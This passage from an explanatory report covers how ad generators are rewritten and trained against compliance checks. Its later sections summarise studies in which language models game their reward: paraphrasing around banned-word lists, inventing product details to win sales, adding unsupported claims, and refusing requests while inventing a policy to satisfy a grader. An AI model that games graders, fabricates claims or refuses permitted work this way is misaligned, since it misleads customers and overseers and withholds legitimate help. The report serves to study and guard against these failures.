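Rewriting raised the success rate by between 16.25 and 35.91 percentage points, but a fairer test compares it with writing a new message. In campaign A, a failed draft was about as likely to pass after rewriting as a new draft was to pass the first time. Rewriting did better in campaign B, where 52% of the failed free-shipping messages passed after rewriting, compared with 30.5% of first drafts. It did worse in campaign C, where 28% of failed drafts passed after rewriting, compared with 41% of first drafts. These comparisons slightly favor rewriting because some of the failed messages that later passed may have needed two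 rewrites.

The type of fault probably explains much of the difference. Campaign B's headers had the tightest limits, between 30 and 40 characters, and length caused 72% of the failures for free delivery and 57% for free shipping. A message whose only fault is its length may need just a small change. Campaign C's messages had to cover several services and suit a particular audience, so a rewrite had more requirements to meet.

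Stopping at the first failure saves some grading, but a message with three faults may run out of attempts before the model gets feedback on the third. Since grading calls are so cheap, it would probably be better to run every check and send the model all the reasons for rejection at once.

### Tencent's R³

Walmart used a general-purpose model because its campaigns and rules changed too often for training to be practical. Tencent, which rejects far more ads, trained a model specifically to correct them. R³, the system Chen and colleagues built there, corrects the speech and on-screen text in video ads.

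The model receives the text and the policy it broke, and returns a list of edits. An edit for one of the superlative claims in the paper might look like this:

```
[{"original": "We are the No.1 education app in the market.",
  "modified": "We are an education app in the market."}]
```

Code finds each original sentence and replaces it, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The system then generates new speech in the speaker's voice, fits it to the timing of the video and updates the subtitles.

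To create training examples, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash correct rejected ads. When it failed, they compared its failed attempts with a later success and had a model write down the lesson, such as deleting a word like "ultimate" instead of looking for a synonym. They gave Gemini these lessons only for ads it couldn't correct without them, because the lessons also made it rewrite more than necessary. They then trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to imitate the successful corrections.

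Next came reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at correcting each ad. The reward for each attempt had four parts:

- **Format** checks that code can read the list and find every original sentence in the ad.
- **Compliance** is 1 if Tencent's violation detector accepts the corrected ad and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Few edits** is 1 for up to seven edited sentences, then falls steadily to 0 if the model edits every sentence. For an ad with 20 sentences and 10 edits, it is 1 − 3/13, or 0.77.
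- **Coherence** is the share of edits that Gemini 3 Flash judges to be fluent and faithful to the original message.

The formula is:

```
reward = a × format + b × compliance
       + compliance × (c × few_edits + d × coherence)
```

In the first stage, the weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* were 0.3, 5, 0 and 0, so the model learned to comply by any means, including heavy rewriting. In the second stage they were 0.1, 5, 0.4 and 0.5, which encouraged smaller and more natural edits. The formula multiplies the last two parts by compliance, so the model gets nothing from them if it leaves a bad ad unchanged. In the second stage, a correction that still breaks policy scores at most 0.1, while a perfect one scores 6.

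### Wording and meaning

Chen and colleagues trained the model on about 11,000 ads and tested it on about 1,000 others. The table shows the share of corrected ads that complied.

| Violation | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B, trained on examples | R³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative claims | 70.88% | 96.70% | 98.90% | 98.90% |
| Absolute claims | 67.95% | 86.32% | 94.87% | 96.58% |
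| Quantitative claims | 69.32% | 83.67% | 91.63% | 93.63% |
| Misleading exaggeration | 31.10% | 65.99% | 69.77% | 76.16% |

Superlatives were almost solved before reinforcement learning began, probably because a sentence often still makes sense without a word such as "No.1".

Misleading exaggeration is harder to correct because the violation is often the main selling point. In "Use this cream and look 20 years younger instantly", changing "20" to "10" or "instantly" to "quickly" leaves the claim misleading. A compliant version has to make a different claim, such as that the cream softens skin. But R³ can't check that claim because it receives only the ad and the policy, not a product record. A rewriter needs the same sources as the checker to correct this kind of claim.

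The coherence reward may add to the difficulty, since it penalises edits that lose key product information. A good correction has to change a message that is itself misleading. Tencent's detector could also be stricter or less consistent about exaggeration than about superlatives, so the rewriting may not explain the whole gap.

### Over-editing

A model can usually make an ad compliant by rewriting most of it, but the advertiser may no longer want the result. Chen and colleagues measured this by training versions of the model with parts of the reward removed. They counted a correction as usable if it was compliant and coherent.

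| Training | Compliant | Edits per ad | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 82.58% | 7.70 | 72.23% |
| Reward for compliance alone | 89.94% | 11.28 | 77.47% |
| Compliance and few edits | 83.43% | 6.31 | 73.37% |
| Compliance, few edits and coherence, in one stage | 83.14% | 6.56 | 77.19% |
| Full method, in two stages | 85.50% | 7.49 | 81.02% |

Rewarding compliance alone gave the highest compliance, but the model edited about 50% more sentences than with the full method. It was not penalized for unnecessary edits, and each one might remove a violation. With the full method, compliance was 4.4 percentage points lower, but the share of usable ads was 3.6 points higher. The full method is a good choice if a reliable check stops the corrected ads that still break policy. If nobody checks them again, rewarding compliance alone is safer.

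When the model was trained with the penalty for edits from the start, instead of in two stages, it made fewer changes but corrected fewer ads, probably because it never learned the larger rewrites that some ads need.

These figures depend on the judges. Chen and colleagues don't say what measured compliance in the test. If the detector that supplied the training reward was used again, the 85.50% shows how often the corrections satisfied that detector, including any that exploited its mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash judged coherence in both training and testing.

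Somewhat reassuringly, R³'s corrections complied 86.53% of the time in a three-day live test, compared with 83.91% for the model trained on examples only, and advertisers were 21% more likely to adopt them. Tencent did not publish the adoption rates themselves. Adoption shows that advertisers liked the new text, but they may accept corrections that still mislead customers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that R³ fits one moderation system and a fixed set of rules, so new rules may require new training data.

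### When should a person decide?

A person should decide how to correct an ad when the information needed isn't in the ad or the product record. If a headline says "Our best-selling headphones", a model can remove the claim, but only someone with access to the sales figures can check whether it is true. People are also useful when an ad has failed several rewrites or when the rejection itself looks wrong. For example, a ban on "free" would wrongly reject "Hands-free calls on the move", so the ban needs an exception and the headline can stay as it is.

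Human review is too expensive to be the first response to every rejection, and reviewers make mistakes too.

Platforms usually leave the final choice to the advertiser. TikTok's *How to quickly fix ads with policy violations after ad submission* (2025) describes a tool that suggests corrections to rejected ads in eight countries, including the United States. The tool can add a disclaimer, tone down an absolute claim or change the words in a video, and the advertiser can preview the result before applying it. In April 2026, Google announced that Ads Advisor, its AI agent for advertisers, would find violations, suggest solutions and confirm that the advertiser had fixed the violations before an appeal. It needs approval before it changes anything.

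An advertiser who thinks Google has made a mistake can appeal instead of editing the ad. After three unsuccessful appeals for the same ad, the advertiser has to contact customer support.

A correction that a person writes or approves also has to go through every check again, because people can miscount characters and overlook conditions.

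## What happens when the generator is trained against the checks?

Filtering and rewriting deal with a bad ad after the generator has written it. A company can instead use the checks as a reward in reinforcement learning, so that the generator learns to write ads that pass. More of its ads will then pass, but some may pass only because the generator has learned which violations the checks miss. This is more likely if the training also rewards sales.

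### Why move the checks into training?

A filter can only choose among the ads it receives. This is a better reason to move the checks into training than the drafts that filtering wastes, since drafts are easy to generate. If a generator has learned from ads that attracted many clicks, its most persuasive drafts may be the ones that break policy, and the filter will leave only the duller ones. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a similar conflict at Baidu, the Chinese search company. They argue that when one stage writes ads and a later stage optimises them, the stages have different goals and much of the text is wasted.

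A company can also train for clicks and leave compliance to other safeguards. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a Meta model that suggests variations on an advertiser's text. Its reward is a score for predicted clicks, minus penalties for length and for drifting too far from the original model, and includes no measure of compliance. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers, those using AdLlama had click-through rates 6.7% higher than those using a model trained to imitate selected ads. Advertisers choose which suggestions to run and can edit them, so someone who knows the product can catch a false claim.

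Meta added the length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long. Training can push a generator toward faults the reward doesn't penalize, even ones as simple as excess length.

### Combining sales and compliance

Ideally, the generator would write the best-selling ad that complies with policy. Reinforcement learning needs a single number, however, so developers usually add the goals together:

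`reward = predicted sales - penalty × violation`

If failing a check only subtracts a penalty from the generator's reward, training can still favour ads that break the rules. Suppose "Waterproof headphones" scores 0.9 for predicted sales and the accurate "Splash-resistant headphones" scores 0.6. With a penalty of 0.2, the false headline still scores 0.7, so training favours it even though the checker flagged it. A penalty of 0.5 would lower its score to 0.4, and training would favour the accurate headline.

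The penalty also has to allow for missed violations. If the checker catches this claim only half the time, a penalty of 0.5 lowers the false headline's score by an average of 0.25, to 0.65, and the headline wins again. Tencent's reward for rewriting ads limits the problem by giving credit for style only to ads that comply.

### Baidu's RELATE

RELATE writes a title and description for a search ad from the user's query, the advertiser's keywords and the landing page. Wang and colleagues at Baidu started with Qwen3-8B and used a dataset of 400,000 real search ads. During training, the model writes five ads for each input.

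A separate model predicts each ad's conversion rate, the share of views that lead to a click and then to a sale or another action the advertiser wants. This prediction serves as one reward, and others cover length, format, relevance and correctness. Each reward applies to the whole ad, because no single word makes an ad relevant or likely to sell.

A blacklisted word is different, since code knows exactly where it occurs. If the penalty applied to the whole ad, training would discourage the harmless words too. RELATE applies it only to the token that caused it, and does the same for phrases that the generator overuses. In simplified form, each token gets this value:

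```
value = (ad's reward - average reward of the five ads)
          / standard deviation of the five rewards
        - a, if the token is on the blacklist
        - b, if the token is part of an overused phrase
```

Training makes tokens with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

Suppose one ad, "The best shoes for wide feet", has a reward of 0.9 and the other four have 0.4. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so every word in the first ad starts with (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.2 = 2. If "best" is on the blacklist and the penalty *a* is 3, "best" gets 2 − 3 = −1 and the other words keep their 2. The generator learns to write similar ads without "best". If *a* is only 1, "best" gets 1, and training encourages the banned word because the ad sells well. With five ads, the whole-ad part can't exceed 2, so any *a* above 2 discourages a blacklisted word.

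Wang and colleagues compared RELATE with Baidu's older generator and with a version of Qwen3-8B that they had fine-tuned on selected ads and whose output they then filtered.

| System | Compliance | Conversions compared with the old system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73.00% | – |
| Fine-tuned model with filters afterwards | 82.70% | +5.25% |
| RELATE | 93.98% | +9.19% |

RELATE reduced the failure rate from the fine-tuned model's 17.30% to 6.02% and still increased conversions in a live test. But a million ads would include about 60,000 failures, so Baidu still needs a filter.

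The compliance figures come from Baidu's automated risk-control system. RELATE's training also used patterns from past violations, so the training and the test may miss the same violations. People compared 300 pairs of ads and preferred RELATE's in 49% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 9%, but they judged meaning and naturalness, not compliance.

In one published example, for a search about correcting short sight, an earlier ad told parents to try a method at home for 15 minutes a day. RELATE's ad left this out but urged them to "Seize the Critical Window for Vision Correction" (in translation). No blacklist would catch this, and a grader would need medical evidence to judge whether such a window exists.

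### What the sales reward did to quality

In an ablation, Wang and colleagues added the rewards one at a time and compared the models after 150 training steps. Semantic quality combines relevance, correctness and risk control.

| Rewards used | Semantic quality | Diversity | Predicted conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.881 | 0.478 | 0.128% |
| Plus conversions | 0.658 | 0.211 | 0.450% |
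| Plus diversity | 0.621 | 0.894 | 0.320% |
| Plus semantic quality | 0.935 | 0.923 | 0.184% |
| RELATE, with penalties on individual tokens | 0.939 | 0.965 | 0.203% |

Adding the conversion reward more than tripled predicted conversions but lowered semantic quality from 0.881 to 0.658. The ads also became much more repetitive. Applying all the constraints restored quality but eliminated about three-quarters of the predicted gain in conversions.

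Compliance may lose fewer conversions than the prediction model estimates. A generator that repeats a few phrases may have found wording that the model overrates, so some of the lost conversions would never have happened. Baidu published live results only for the complete system, so its data can't be used to test this. Applying penalties to individual tokens made little difference to quality or conversions.

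### The sales experiment in *Moloch's Bargain*

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou tested what happens when models are rewarded for sales but not for compliance. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches from real product descriptions, with instructions to stay true to the description. GPT-4o mini then simulated customers who read two pitches and chose which product to buy. Some customers had short biographies, and others had only demographic details, such as age and income.

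El and Zou trained each model either on the winning pitches alone or on both the winning pitches and the customers' comments. GPT-4o then checked the new pitches for misrepresentation, using a question based on US consumer law. Its judgments matched human labels on 18 of 20 pitches.

| Model and training | Customers | Gain in win rate (percentage points) | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
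|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | Biographies | 0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, with comments | Biographies | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches | Biographies | 6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, with comments | Biographies | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | Demographics | 3.99 | 1.17% | 1.27% |
| Qwen, with comments | Demographics | 7.75 | 1.17% | 1.23% |
| Llama, winning pitches | Demographics | 8.82 | 2.44% | 2.70% |
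| Llama, with comments | Demographics | 7.09 | 2.44% | 3.58% |

The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The sales figure is for Llama trained on winning pitches, and the deception figure is for Llama trained with comments. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in every thousand. The untrained model's rate varied from 1.76% to 2.54% between runs, so that rise could be due to chance.

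However, misrepresentation rose in all eight comparisons. The clearest case is the last row, where every run of the trained model had a higher rate than every run of the untrained one. The link with sales is weaker, because Qwen's largest increase in misrepresentation came with almost no gain in sales.

One product was a case for a Garmin watch. Before training, the pitch from the model (Llama or Qwen) did not mention the material. After training on winning pitches, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials". After training with comments, it mentioned "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description did not mention silicone.

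El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches to people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). They saw only the two pitches, so they could not penalise invented details. Real customers might do so by returning the product or leaving a bad review.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) later found a much larger effect outside advertising, in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained small models to act as prosecutors, using evidence from historical trials to persuade a simulated juror. When the models were rewarded only for persuasion and the juror was sceptical, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

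Wei and colleagues then tried several remedies. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt and training on clean examples both helped at first, but the benefit faded as the models were trained for persuasion. Models taught to recognise invented claims did so almost perfectly, but still used about as many forbidden tactics as before. Adding a penalty to the reward worked better and cut forbidden tactics by more than half, though it reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced false statements. It also made the models less persuasive than those trained without the penalty.

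### How a generator learns to satisfy a checker

A generator doesn't need to intend to evade a checker. Training makes whatever passed more likely, including violations that passed by mistake.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 ads break policy, and 80 of those contain a word on the banned list. After training, the generator still writes 100 bad ads, but only five contain a listed word, because the rest use paraphrases such as "Swim to your favourite songs" instead of "Waterproof". The share of ads that pass the list rises from 99.2% to 99.95%, while the share of violations it catches falls from 80% to 5%. The company's reports would show an improvement even though just as many ads break policy.

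A generator trained against a list of rules is likely to get around it by exaggerating. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models told to promote sponsored books embellished their descriptions of them 43 percentage points more often than descriptions of other books, while outright fabrication rose by only 3 points. Those models had no special training, but training that rewards sales would favour the same kind of language if it persuades customers to buy.

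A model grader can also reward style over substance. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a small model against a grader that reasons before giving a score. The model learned to refuse a request, invent a policy that the request supposedly broke, and add that the refusal was appropriate. Other graders gave these answers high scores too. An ad generator might learn to add "independently verified" to its claims, which would raise its score from a grader that doesn't check for evidence and add another unsupported claim to the ad.

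Most exploitation is less dramatic. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with a grader checking each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models then reviewed the grader's decisions. The table lists the mistakes they found, with invented advertising examples.

| Grader's mistake | Share of mistakes | What it might look like in an ad |
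|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | The ad must state the price and delivery charge but gives only the price |
| Assumes something the text doesn't state | 34.6% | The grader reads "Free returns" as including the condition that the box is unopened |
| Accepts something related but different | 29.4% | The grader accepts "Tested in our lab" as a statement of splash resistance |

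Among the medical criteria that GPT-4o mini, as the grader, newly marked as met, the share that all three reviewers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A stronger grader therefore reduces the problem a lot but doesn't remove it.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more optimistic and argues that training can tolerate a grader's errors. The two results may be compatible, because random errors partly cancel out over many ads, whereas a generator can learn to exploit consistent errors. The paper also used its most expensive graders only for testing, and acknowledges that these could share biases with the grader used in training.

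An ad generator trained against an overly strict grader would learn to avoid acceptable claims. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, a grader that contributed to the reward flagged 77% of cases as violations, while people flagged 20%. A generator trained on such verdicts might write "Great headphones for every day" for every pair it advertises.

### Keeping one checker outside training

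If the grader used in training is also the only test, nobody will notice when the generator starts exploiting it. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the weak grader's scores for the model rose almost to the end of training. But the model's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) detects this by grading the same answers every 20 training steps with both the training grader and a stronger model from another family. It tracks the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that only the training grader marks as met. An advertiser could stop training when the gap widens and return to an earlier version of the generator.

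Using a different model family isn't enough to make a checker independent. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studied models trained on school maths against a grader without an answer key. According to the summary in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the grader passed more answers, but the number of correct answers did not rise, and the errors also fooled graders from other families.

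The outside checker should therefore have information that the generator can't influence, such as the product record, the evidence for each claim and human judgments. It should also ask broader questions than the training grader. Mahmoud and colleagues' reviewers preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of questions when they used the training criteria, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the criteria. For ads, the outside checker could assess the overall impression as well as repeat the policy's questions.

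Exact rules are safer to use in training because a generator can't get an overlong ad past a character limit by rewording it at the same length. In Peng and colleagues' tests of instruction following, checking such rules with code worked slightly better than relying on a model grader alone. The same code should still run before publication, since training makes violations less likely but not impossible.

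An outside checker costs little to run if it checks only samples during training. Checking 2,000 ads every 20 steps in a 200-step run means 20,000 ads, which would cost about $100 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at the prices and prompt length used earlier. A grader inside training has to score every attempt, and Liu, Yu and colleagues used as many machines to run their reasoning grader as to train the model. Experts cost more than the outside checker, since having two of them label 500 ads costs $5,000 at a combined $10 an ad.

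The outside checker will also reject some acceptable ads, and these will make up a larger share of its rejections if training succeeds. Suppose it catches 90% of violations and wrongly rejects 5% of acceptable ads. If 17.30% of the ads break policy, as with Baidu's fine-tuned model, 79% of its rejections are correct. At RELATE's rate of 6.02%, only 54% are correct. A manager might conclude that the checker has become worse and remove it, although its error rates haven't changed.

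Finally, the company has to keep some useful data out of training. The best grader and the most careful expert labels would probably improve the generator if they were part of the reward, but then they could no longer provide an independent test. The outside checker also loses its independence, though more slowly, if the company keeps adjusting the generator until it passes. To avoid this, the company can set aside some products and expert labels for a final test, and replace them once it has used the results to change the generator.
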